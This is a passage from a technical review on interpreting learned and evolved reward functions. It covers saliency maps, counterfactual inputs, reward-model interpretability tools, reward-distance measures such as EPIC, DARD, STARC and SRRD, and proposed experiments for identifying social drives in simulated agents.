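With some negative first-layer weights, even opposite output signs can produce inequity aversion. For example, ReLU(*m* − *o* + 20) − 2 × ReLU(*m* − *o*) equals 20 minus the gap between the players, as long as the gap is below 20. The output signs alone are therefore consistent with a cap, a taste for being ahead or a dislike of inequality. A researcher needs all the weights and a record of the totals players reach to tell these apart.

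### Saliency and occlusion

A researcher can plot the reward against two totals, but not against every pixel of an image. For larger networks, gradient saliency is a common first step. The researcher feeds in one input, such as a picture of a game, and calculates how much the reward would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The resulting map shows which pixels the reward is most sensitive to.

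When both players have 3, saliency in the small cap network is +1 for each player's total, while in the small comparison network it is +1 for the agent's total and −1 for the other player's. Saliency therefore distinguishes the two networks, but it doesn't reveal the cap. Unit B is inactive at that point and small changes don't activate it, so the cap network appears to reward group consumption without limit.

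Occlusion makes bigger changes to the picture. The researcher blurs one patch at a time and records how much the reward changes, which gives a heat map. This works better when the relevant objects cover many pixels. The map shows which regions affect the reward, but not what the network computes from them.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tried these methods on networks they had trained to reproduce known rewards, so they could check the results. In the Atari game Seaquest, the score display mattered most. The displayed score changes at the same moment as the reward, so the network could predict the reward by detecting a change in those pixels. In Breakout, where the display updates one step late, the position of the ball mattered most. An evolved social reward could depend on a similar shortcut if, say, agents changed colour when they ate.

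Researchers also use heat maps to explain what a network is doing, but they seldom test these explanations. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that were based on saliency maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. One popular idea, based on tunnels lighting up on the map, was that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels through the wall of bricks. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel lit up more in some positions than in others, which would not happen if the agent had a general concept of a tunnel. In another game, enemies near the player seemed to light up more, but moving them closer had almost no effect on how much they lit up.

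These experiments were on policies, but the lesson applies equally to reward networks. Saliency maps help researchers form hypotheses, which they then have to test by changing something in the game.

### Inputs that never occur in the game

Michaud and colleagues made a saliency map of a reward network learned in a small grid world. The goal appears at either the top left or the bottom right, and the true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The environment computes this reward from two images, one from before the move, which shows where the goal is, and one from after. But the saliency map suggested that the learned network relied almost entirely on the image from after the move.

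The researchers guessed that the network gave 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if none was. This rule gives the right answer in ordinary play, because the goal disappears only when the agent stands on it. They then fed the network counterfactual inputs, in this case pictures they had made by hand.

| Constructed picture | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
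| Two goals, with the agent covering one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, with the agent covering one | 1 | Negative |

The network had learned to penalize visible goals. A social reward could have the same flaw. A network that seems to reward feeding hungry neighbours may instead be penalizing the sight of a hungry neighbour, in which case chasing the neighbour away would avoid the penalty just as well as feeding it.

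Constructed inputs are slow to make, and they test only the hypotheses that someone has thought of. A strange output also may not lead to strange behaviour. When Michaud and colleagues put two goals in the game itself, the network's outputs were wrong, but agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal still raised the output a little, which was enough for the agents to learn from. They would fail badly in a world with an object that deletes all the goals, because the network would reward them for going to that object.

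Saliency, occlusion and constructed inputs all measure changes in a reward network's output, so they cannot show whether those changes affect the optimal behaviour. Multiplying every reward by a thousand changes all the outputs but leaves the optimal behaviour the same. Swapping the rewards of the two best outcomes can change the behaviour completely, even when the numbers hardly change.

### Comparing two courses of action

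A constructed picture may show a situation that no sequence of moves could produce, and a single picture can't show how the network rewards a plan that takes several steps. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) compares whole stretches of behaviour instead. The paper's program takes a reward function, a policy trained on it and a recording of that policy in action. It picks a moment in the recording, makes the agent act differently from then on, and shows both versions with the average reward for each.

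If a car gets a reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, a viewer might guess that the reward function penalizes swerving or being close to the other lane. One pair is rarely enough to tell which guess is right, so the program searches for informative pairs. It favours short pairs that differ a lot in reward but little in behaviour, start at a moment when the choice matters, and add information to the pairs already shown. It also favours alternatives that a trained agent could plausibly choose.

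Wehner and colleagues tested the pairs on a reward function for rescuing people from a burning building. They showed the pairs to a neural network that stood in for a human viewer, and it became better at predicting the rewards of new behaviour, though not perfect. It is not yet known whether people would learn as much. Games with several learning agents are more complicated because when one agent acts differently, the others react, so the two versions differ in everyone's behaviour.

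### Removing what makes no difference

Sometimes a reward is hard to read because much of it has no effect on what the agent should do. Potential-based shaping assigns a value to each state and adds to the reward the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the present one, which leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use this shaping to look for a simpler equivalent of any reward function that depends on the present state, the action and the next state. Their program searches for state values that bring as many rewards as possible close to zero or, in another version, make the reward change as smoothly as possible over time.

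In one test, the true reward was 1 at a single goal on a ten-by-ten grid and 0 elsewhere. Jenner and Gleave disguised it by shaping it with the distance to the goal, or with random numbers, until the pattern was hard to see on a plot. The program recovered something close to the original goal. It did less well with rewards that networks had learned from examples of behaviour or from comparisons between behaviours, and its versions of these rewards remained noisy. They think the remaining noise reflects errors in what the networks had learned, since shaping could not account for it.

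Simplifying an evolved reward function could delete the part that selection favoured. Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that two reward functions with the same optimal behaviour can differ in how easily an agent learns that behaviour, and evolved rewards often succeed because they help a limited learner. A taste that mainly helps a child to learn is still a drive, so the part that helps learning may be the most interesting one for a comparison with human drives.

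### Rewards that depend on the past

All of these methods are easier to use when the reward depends only on what is happening now. Wang and colleagues' networks depend on the past only through the fading totals, which compress it into five numbers. Zheng and colleagues' network receives the agent's whole history, so its reward for visiting object A depends on what the agent has already tried. With three objects, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences for the first twenty visits, without counting the different outcomes each visit could have.

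Saliency can show which past steps affect the present reward, but only for one history at a time. If a researcher edits a history to lower the reward from object A on the third visit, the recorded fourth visit may no longer make sense, because an agent with that experience might have gone elsewhere. Repeated tests also interfere with one another, and Atrey and colleagues warn that their approach would work poorly for repeated interventions on networks with memory. The simplification method assigns a value to each state, and here it would have to assign one to each history.

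Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by looking for patterns in the reward over many lives, such as the penalty shortly before the objects change value. But they had designed the world and knew when the change would come. In a social reward, the relevant event might be a favour from one agent hundreds of steps earlier. Two scenes that look identical could then bring opposite rewards, and a researcher who examined only the scenes could not tell why.

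### Tools built for language models

Most research on explaining reinforcement learning does not focus on the reward function. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of events or a single action, with no category for the reward function. Research on language models has given it more attention, because developers often train these models with a reward model, a separate network that scores answers and is trained on people's choices between them. Reward models can have billions of weights.

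Single units in such a network often respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The hope is that each feature will correspond to one recognizable thing. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built one into a reward model, so that the score is a weighted sum of the active features. The language model GPT-4o then described each feature based on the texts that activated it.

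When the researchers changed the weight of one safety-related feature, the scores of safe answers to safety-related prompts rose, and other scores hardly changed. This is good evidence that the feature does what they thought. The written descriptions of features are less convincing. For a feature labelled "ethical considerations", one of the example texts is a polite offer to answer further questions.

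*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares two ways of finding which parts of a reward model matter. Attribution calculates how much each component adds to the score. Activation patching runs the network on a preferred answer and a rejected one, copies a component's activity from one run into the other, and measures how the score changes. In one example, the last layers added the most to the score, but replacing their activity had almost no effect, while replacing the activity of the first layers had a very large one. Nadaf suggests that other paths through the network can compensate for a late component, whereas all later layers depend on the early ones.

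Attribution did not predict the effect of patching in either reward model tested. The comparison used only one pair of answers for each of three qualities in each model, so it can't establish how large the mismatch usually is. It does show that a component can add a lot to the reward without being necessary for it.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of reward models written in ordinary language. A language model, the explainer, looks at two answers and names a behaviour that the reward model seems to favour, such as breaking a solution into ordered steps. Another language model adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the first score rises and the second falls. The paper then trains the explainer to prefer explanations that pass. For one reward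 model, this raised the pass rate from 32% to 48%, the best result in the study, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without this training. Even after training on the test, the explainer fails it more than half the time, and its explanations usually sound reasonable whether or not they pass.

Researchers would have to change several things before using these tools on evolved social rewards:

- **Size and input.** A network with two hidden units has nothing for an autoencoder to break down. Zhang and colleagues used 50 million text sequences to train theirs, and five running totals contain far less variety, however long the game lasts. The tool would make sense only for larger networks with richer inputs, such as images of other agents.
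- **Descriptions.** GPT-4o can read the texts that activate a feature, but someone would have to translate game states into words for it. A model trained on human writing may then reach for human terms such as "sharing" or "revenge", whether or not they fit.
- **What to compare.** A reward model gives one score to a whole answer, while an evolved reward arrives at every step. A test would have to compare totals over matched episodes, such as one in which a neighbour finds food and one in which it doesn't.

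Matched episodes may be easier to produce than matched texts. A researcher can restart a simulation from a saved state and change exactly one thing, whereas a language model that rewrites an answer may change more than intended. Activation patching needs only a matched pair and access to the network, so it could probably be adapted first.

### Searching only among readable rewards

Another option is to restrict the outer search to rewards that people can read. Dridi and Akçay's formula is a simple example, in which the researchers chose the terms and the search set the three coefficients. A symbolic search also selects the terms. It starts from a list of inputs and operations, such as adding, multiplying or taking the larger of two numbers, and combines them into formulas or short programs. Niekum, Barto and Spector evolved reward functions as programs in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function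 Search* (2010). In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues had a language model write reward functions as code and revise them based on how well the agents had learned.

Readable formulas and programs are also uncommon in research on policies. Among 54 studies in Saulières's survey that learn a readable policy directly, four use equations and three use programs. The others use forms such as decision trees, lists of rules or hierarchies of subtasks.

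Rules written in plain English are even easier to read. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) placed six language-model agents on a small grid, where two teams gathered materials for building projects. Every ten turns, an overseer eliminated the agent that had contributed least. A language model repeatedly rewrote the agents' rules, and the search kept the versions that scored well on a mixture of productivity, survival and lack of conflict. The best version has seven rules in order of priority, and the first is to deposit needed resources immediately. It scored 0.556 out of a possible 0.6, while instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249.

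These agents follow the rules without learning from them, so the rules are closer to a policy than to a reward function. Even so, readable text can contain unused parts, just as a network can. The seventh rule, which sounds like a principle of reciprocity, forbids aggression unless the agent has been attacked. The agents with these rules showed no aggression, so they never used the exception.

Restricting the search also limits it to formulas built from the listed inputs and operations. The search becomes harder too, because changing one symbol can change the reward abruptly, and meta-gradient methods require smooth changes. Kumar and colleagues ran three searches with a single population each, which ended at 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536. The worst had got stuck on rules that made the agents spend their time talking. Two searches, each with three populations that exchanged their best rules, reached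 0.530 and 0.577. Limiting the length of formulas can also exclude the best reward, but without a limit, the search may produce formulas that nobody can understand.

Written rules create a further problem for comparisons with human drives. A language model can interpret an instruction to share only because it has learned from human writing. If agents cooperate after reading the instruction, they are relying on human norms they already had, so the search has not rediscovered those norms independently. A formula built from payoffs and distances avoids this problem.

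## When do two reward functions count as the same?

Even reward functions written as short formulas can be hard to compare, because rescaling or shaping can change every reward without changing the best behaviour. Shaping can also look much like a social drive.

### A taste for company that cancels out

In potential-based shaping, every state has a number Φ, called its potential, and each step brings an extra reward of

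$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *s* is the state before the step, *s'* is the state after it, and γ is the agent's discount. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, proved that this extra reward never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment and whatever else the agent is rewarded for.

Suppose the potential is 1 when the agent is near its companion and 0 elsewhere, and the discount is 0.9.

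| Step | Calculation | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 0.9 × 1 − 0 | 0.9 |
| Staying with the companion | 0.9 × 1 − 1 | −0.1 |
| Leaving | 0.9 × 0 − 1 | −1 |
| Staying away | 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 0 |

These numbers suggest an animal that seeks closeness and suffers at separation, two of the marks of attachment. But suppose the agent arrives, stays for two steps and leaves. With each reward discounted by how late it comes, the visit is worth

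$$0.9 - 0.1(0.9) - 0.1(0.81) - 1(0.729) = 0$$

The same thing happens on any path. Each potential enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

An agent that starts and ends away from its companion therefore gains nothing in total, however often it visits. An agent that arrives and stays forever also gains nothing, because the small penalties for staying eventually add up to the 0.9 it received on arrival. Once it has learned this, the agent would not give up any food to see its companion. The one exception is an agent whose life ends beside its companion. After *T* steps, it keeps 0.9 to the power of *T*, which is 0.12 after 20 steps and practically nothing after a few hundred.

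The extra reward does affect an agent that is still learning. A newborn that knows nothing about later steps gets 0.9 for approaching its companion, so it approaches. With experience, it learns that being near the companion is worth 1 less than it would otherwise be, which exactly offsets the attraction. Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for Q-learning and similar methods, shaping has the same effect as setting the agent's initial values to the potential. For these methods, the companion reward amounts to an inborn guess about where good things happen, which experience can correct.

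The cancellation depends on the exact reward values. Suppose the agent gets 1 for arriving, 0 for each step it stays and −1 for leaving, and still discounts by 0.9. The same visit is now worth 1 − 0.729 = 0.271, so the agent has a real preference for company. The rewards for arriving and leaving barely changed, so those two alone can't distinguish the cases. Kanagawa and Doya's prey receive their social reward at every step while a neighbour is in view, so it does not cancel in this way.

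### What behaviour leaves open

Watching what an agent does may not settle whether two reward functions are the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function, even with unlimited data.

An optimal policy shows which actions are best in each state, but not by how much. It is consistent with every reward function that makes the same actions best, a much larger set than shaping and rescaling produce. Recordings of an optimal agent are even less informative, because they contain little information about situations the agent never enters.

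An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its reward function than a perfect one, provided the mistakes follow a known pattern. In a common model called Boltzmann rationality, the agent chooses better actions more often, and the odds depend on the difference in value. If it shares a meal 73% of the time and eats alone 27%, sharing is worth one unit more on the model's scale. A perfect agent would always share, so nobody could measure the difference from its choices.

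Even the noisy agent's behavior does not reveal whether its reward includes potential-based shaping, or how the reward is divided among the possible results of an action. Suppose a companion smiles half the time when the agent gives it food. One reward function assigns 2 to a smile and 0 to no smile. Another assigns 1 to giving food, whether or not the companion smiles. Giving food is worth 1 on average under both, so agents with these two functions behave identically. If the companion starts to smile nine times out of ten, giving food becomes worth 1.8 under the first function and stays at 1 under the second.

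Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose someone infers a reward function from an agent's choices in one environment, and then some actions begin to have different consequences. The original choices are compatible with any average reward for those actions. The proof requires that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, which is natural when a reward depends on how others respond.

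Comparisons between short stretches of behaviour are more informative. If an observer can get noisy judgements about every possible stretch, down to single steps, only the rewards for impossible steps remain unknown. Noiseless judgements reveal less because they give a ranking but not the size of the differences. The result for noisy judgements depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

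### EPIC

With a simulated agent, nobody has to guess the reward from behaviour, because researchers can run the reward network on any input they like. They still need a way to compare its outputs with those of another network. The usual approach was to train an agent on each reward and compare how the agents behaved, but a bad result could then come from the reward or from the training. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a direct comparison called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It has three steps:

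1. Choose a sample of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, along with a spread of states and actions to average over.
2. Remove any shaping from both reward functions. For each transition, compute

$$R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\, \bar{m}$$

3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted rewards, and convert it into the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

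Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for a transition that starts in *s*, with the action and the next state drawn at random, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of *m* over all starting states. In the companion example, with both states equally likely, the average reward is −0.55 for a transition that starts near the companion, 0.45 for one that starts away from it, and −0.05 overall. The adjusted reward for arriving is then 0.9 + 0.9(−0.55) − 0.45 − 0.9(−0.05) = 0. The other three adjusted rewards are also 0. An agent rewarded for food and for the companion potential is therefore at distance 0 from an agent rewarded only for food.

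An EPIC distance of 1 means that the adjusted rewards are exact opposites, while unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart. In one test on a three-by-three grid, two reward functions favoured the same path as long as the agent never slipped. One of them put a cliff beside the path, which made a detour worthwhile under that function if the agent sometimes slipped. EPIC gave a distance of 0.27 between the two, while comparing the behaviour of agents that never slip would have found no difference.

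Gleave and colleagues then trained agents in a maze using several learned approximations of a known reward. They also tested the rewards in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward, random exploration | EPIC distance, random and expert behaviour mixed | Return in first maze | Return in second maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
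| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from labelled rewards | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward went with good performance in both mazes. The researchers wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, by hand to make EPIC fail. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot, so Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any of the learned ones, although agents trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Social drives could easily cause the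 same problem. For example, attachment shows most clearly under threat, and a sample of peaceful foraging might contain no threats.

EPIC also comes with a guarantee about regret, the amount of reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong function. If an agent optimises $R_B$ when $R_A$ is the true reward, its regret is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

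Here ‖*R*‖ is the typical size of the rewards, and *K* is larger the more the sample underrepresents situations that optimal agents reach. With a uniform sample, *K* can be as high as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For nine states and four actions that is 324, so the limit can be too loose to be useful.

### DARD

EPIC's averages include impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room in one step. A hand-written formula still gives a sensible reward for such a jump, but a trained network has never received an input like it, so its output could be anything.

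Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced these random jumps with predictions. Their measure, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a model of the environment to work out which states could follow:

$$R(s,a,s') - m_T(s) + \gamma\, m_T(s') - \gamma\, k(s,s')$$

The average $m_T(s)$ now covers only the steps the model predicts from *s*. The last term, $k(s,s')$, is the average reward for going from a state that could follow *s* to one that could follow *s'*. These two states may still not be connected by a single step, but they are at least close together.

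In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal among bouncing balls. The researchers wrote a reward function that equalled a shaped version of the true one for every possible transition and returned random noise for impossible ones. EPIC still measured a distance of 0.642 between the two functions, while DARD measured 0. In a second experiment, with a robot arm, EPIC placed a reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true reward than one learned from labels (0.165 against 0.182). But agents trained on the reward learned from comparisons scored 32.8, while those trained on the one learned from labels scored 82.3. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, with distances of 0.064 for comparisons and 0.050 for labels.

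DARD works only if the environment stays much the same. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly where neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, because noise in the network then outweighs the differences. Kanagawa and Doya's prey evolved a reward for closeness that changes smoothly as a neighbour approaches, so DARD could well work poorly on it.

### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argued in *STARC* that neither EPIC nor DARD gives adequate guarantees. EPIC limits regret relative to the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the agent's choices barely affect its total reward. For instance, adding a companion potential of 1,000 to a food reward of 1 makes the rewards much larger, but the agent can still gain or lose only the food. EPIC can also report a difference between two reward functions that rank all policies identically in every environment.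 DARD has no proven limit on regret, and its adjusted reward might not favour the same policies as the original.

STARC, or Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of measures that work as follows:

1. Remove shaping, and also average each action's reward over its possible results. One method picks a fixed policy, such as moving at random, and computes the value *V* of each state under it. The adjusted reward is the average of *R*(*s*, *a*, *S'*) − *V*(*s*) + γ*V*(*S'*) over the states *S'* that the action can lead to.
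2. Divide the result by its overall size, so that rescaling makes no difference.
3. Measure how far apart the two results are.

In the companion example, *V* is −1 near the companion and 0 elsewhere, so the adjusted reward for arriving is 0.9 − 0 + 0.9(−1) = 0, just as with EPIC.

A STARC distance *d* is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Suppose an agent switches from policy π₁ to π₂, and the reward function $R_2$ rates π₂ at least as highly. Its loss under $R_1$ is then limited by

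$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1,R_2)$$

where *J*₁ is the total reward a policy can expect under $R_1$, and *U* is a constant. The part in brackets is the difference between the best and worst possible results, so the loss is measured against what is actually at stake. Skalse and colleagues also proved a limit in the other direction: if the distance is large, there is some pair of policies for which the loss is large too.

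They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC measure, 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. Estimates in a larger environment were less accurate. For a robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. The distances were still in a sensible order, rising to 1.26 for a reward that added a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward.

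Averaging over results also makes it harder to identify a drive. When the companion smiles half the time, STARC treats the reward for smiles and the reward for giving as identical, whereas EPIC would treat them as different. An engineer who will deploy the agent only in that environment can ignore the distinction, but a psychologist would want to know whether the agent is rewarded for smiles or for giving.

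### Comparing rewards from a few observed steps

All of these measures work best with plenty of data. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, while an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. When transitions are missing from the sample, the potentials no longer cancel. In a small example where the correct adjusted reward was always the same, EPIC's results had a standard deviation of 0 with full data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

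Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), takes its averages from steps that follow one another in the data:

$$\begin{aligned}&R(s,a,s') - M(s,S_2) + \gamma\left[M(s',S_1) - M(S_3,S_4)\right]\\ &\quad + \gamma\left[M(S_3,S_6) - M(S_2,S_6)\right] + \gamma^2\left[M(S_1,S_5) - M(S_4,S_5)\right]\end{aligned}$$

*M* is the average reward for going from the first state or group of states in the brackets to the second. $S_1$ and $S_2$ contain the states that follow *s'* and *s*, respectively. $S_3$ contains every starting state in the sample, and $S_4$ contains the states that follow those. $S_5$ and $S_6$ contain the states that follow $S_1$ and $S_2$, respectively. The terms on the first line would leave some potentials uncancelled, so the other four terms cancel them. If the sample contains nearly all the steps that really follow one another, the worst possible error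 from leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

When agents on a 20-by-20 grid could move only to adjacent squares, the data covered less than 10% of conceivable transitions. Under this restriction, EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation computed without removing shaping, while SRRD came much closer to the correct distance of 0. The researchers also used the distances to identify which of several agents a reward function came from, in seven settings with four kinds of reward each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. With game scores from the combat game StarCraft II, for example, SRRD identified the correct agent 76.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for EPIC and 69.5% for DARD.

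Nyanhongo and colleagues did not include STARC in these tests. They argue that computing a policy's value can take about as much work as training an agent, and comparing reward functions directly is supposed to avoid that work. Their own measure removes only potential-based shaping, and its advantage shrank on rewards inferred from behaviour, which may contain other distortions.

### What these measures leave out

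Like Jenner and Gleave's simplification, these measures discard shaping, even if a search selected it because it speeds up learning. If food tends to be near adults, a companion potential would lead young agents to food before they had learned where to look, so they would eat more over their lives. All four measures would still put the agents' reward function at distance 0 from the same function without that potential, at least with complete data.

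The measures also ignore any constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect an ideal learner but can greatly affect a simple one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example based on Dridi and Akçay's formula, the four rewards were 28.5, 13, 7 and 4.5. Since all were positive, agents could get stuck cooperating with a defector. If we subtract 10 from each, the rewards become 18.5, 3, −3 and −5.5, and the distance between the two reward functions is 0. Yet the agent now learns to stop cooperating with a defector, and its rewards have the same signs as those of the successful type called Manipulator.

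Researchers could also report a plain Pearson distance. In the bouncing-ball experiment, the shaped version of the true reward was 0.642 from the original by that measure and 0 by DARD, so the two rewards differed only in shaping. Neither distance shows whether the shaping helps, but researchers could test that by training new agents with and without it and comparing their early lives.

A large reward for food can also mask differences in a small social term. Suppose that, after adjustment, the social part varies a tenth as much as the food part and is unrelated to it. The reward functions of an agent that likes company and one that dislikes it equally strongly would then be only about 0.1 apart, although their social parts alone would be 1 apart, the maximum. Researchers should therefore compare the intrinsic rewards separately whenever they can.

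### When other agents are learning too

In a game with several learners, the closest thing to an optimal policy is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell to such games and proves that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. *ARMS* (2026) shows that, in deterministic environments, replacing each agent's reward function with an order-equivalent one also preserves the equilibria.

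But a game can have many equilibria, and these theorems don't determine which one the agents will reach. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) warns that a fixed shaping reward may lead learners to a less desirable equilibrium, and *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that shaping can improve or worsen a group's performance.

In a simple hunting game, two animals can each catch a rabbit alone, worth 2, or catch a deer together, worth 4 to each. Hunting deer alone brings nothing. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt rabbits and one where both hunt deer. Two animals that start far apart may settle for rabbits and never discover deer. A companion potential could bring them together early enough to catch one, and they would then have good reason to continue. Both equilibria exist with or without the potential, and the distance between the two reward functions is 0, but a pair that learns to hunt deer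 gets twice as much food as a pair that settles for rabbits.

DARD and STARC have a further problem when other agents are learning, because both require information about what tends to follow each action. In a social setting, that depends on how the others behave, which may change as they learn. The distance between the reward for smiles and the reward for giving would change with the companion's habits, even though neither reward function had changed. Skalse and colleagues list multi-agent settings as future work.

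### The missing human reward function

Calculating any of these distances requires two reward functions that accept the same states and actions, and nobody has such a function for a human being. The Fehr–Schmidt formula applies only to the payoffs of a single game, and its estimated coefficients vary between games. Empathy and attachment don't have even a formula this limited.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, so it could in principle supply the human reward function for the comparison. But it has to assume a model of how people act on what they want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such a model will never be entirely correct. Most models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, and neither is true of most people.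 With a model that takes behaviour at face value, we would also infer that the avoidant infants in Ainsworth's test did not care about their mothers, despite their raised heart rates.

Researchers could use a hand-written reward as a stand-in for a human reward function. Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse formula and Wang and colleagues' evolved networks both use fading totals of each player's apples, so researchers could include those totals in the state and calculate the EPIC distance between the formula and a network. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so the network's distance from a human reward function is at most its distance from the formula plus the formula's distance from the human function. That last distance is unknown, so a close match between the network and the formula would be only weak evidence that the network resembles a human reward function.

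The measures are more immediately useful for comparing one evolved reward with another. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by distance, reasoning that a result several methods reach is more likely to be right. Applied to separate runs of a search, this would show whether networks with different weights compute much the same function. Nobody has established this for Cleanup or Harvest. The sample would have to include situations from all the runs, or a reward that mattered in only one of them could go unnoticed, as Mirage did.

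## Which experiments could tell a social drive from a substitute?

Without a human reward function, researchers can't measure how far an evolved one is from it. They can still ask whether an agent has a particular social drive or only something that leads to the same behaviour. In simulations, they can test this in ways that would be impossible or cruel with people.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

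Suppose a woman shares her lunch with a colleague every day. She may enjoy sharing and act sensibly on that preference. She may hate sharing, but be so bad at getting what she wants that she always does the opposite. Or she may want nothing and share by reflex. Her behavior fits all three explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a formal version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner that turns it into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because one such planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

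Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and the reflex explanation contains almost nothing else, so it is about as short as possible. A realistic account of someone's wishes and biases is longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner, so that a person who pursues kindness becomes one who fails to pursue cruelty, adds hardly any length. Part of the argument depends on which languages for writing explanations count as reasonable, and Armstrong and Mindermann call some of these results semi-formal.

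More observation doesn't help either, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. People can read each other's motives, but they start with shared assumptions about how people think and make mistakes.

A simulation removes much of this problem because the researchers wrote the learning algorithm, so they know the planner. But they can still mistake a learned value for a reward. Prey that follow their neighbours because food tends to be nearby look just like prey that are rewarded for company itself.

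### A fresh agent with nothing to gain

To rule out learned value, researchers can freeze the discovered reward function, give it to an agent with an untrained policy, and put that agent in a world where the social act brings no other benefit. For example, one of Wang and colleagues' reward networks could train a new agent in a room with a button that sends one of the agent's apples to a neighbour. The neighbour can't return the favour, clean a river or fire a beam. If the agent still learns to press the button, it can't have learned to do so because pressing brought it more apples.

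The test needs two comparison groups. Agents in the first learn only from their own apples, which shows whether they press without the intrinsic reward. Agents in the second have the discovered reward, but their button destroys the apple. If they press just as often, the neighbour's gain isn't why they press. The original agents would be poor subjects because they might keep pressing for a while out of habit.

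Hughes and colleagues ran a similar dictator test with hand-written inequity aversion. For the evolved networks, the test is still a proposal.

If the newcomer never presses, the reward function may simply be bad at training beginners. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) showed that a reward function learned from human preferences can work for the agent that trained alongside it and still fail to train a new agent from scratch. Wang and colleagues' networks could have this weakness because their agents inherited policies, so the later networks rarely had to train a beginner. The weakness is less likely in Kanagawa and Doya's prey because every newborn started with a blank policy. In both cases, researchers should first check that a new agent can learn from the reward in the original environment.

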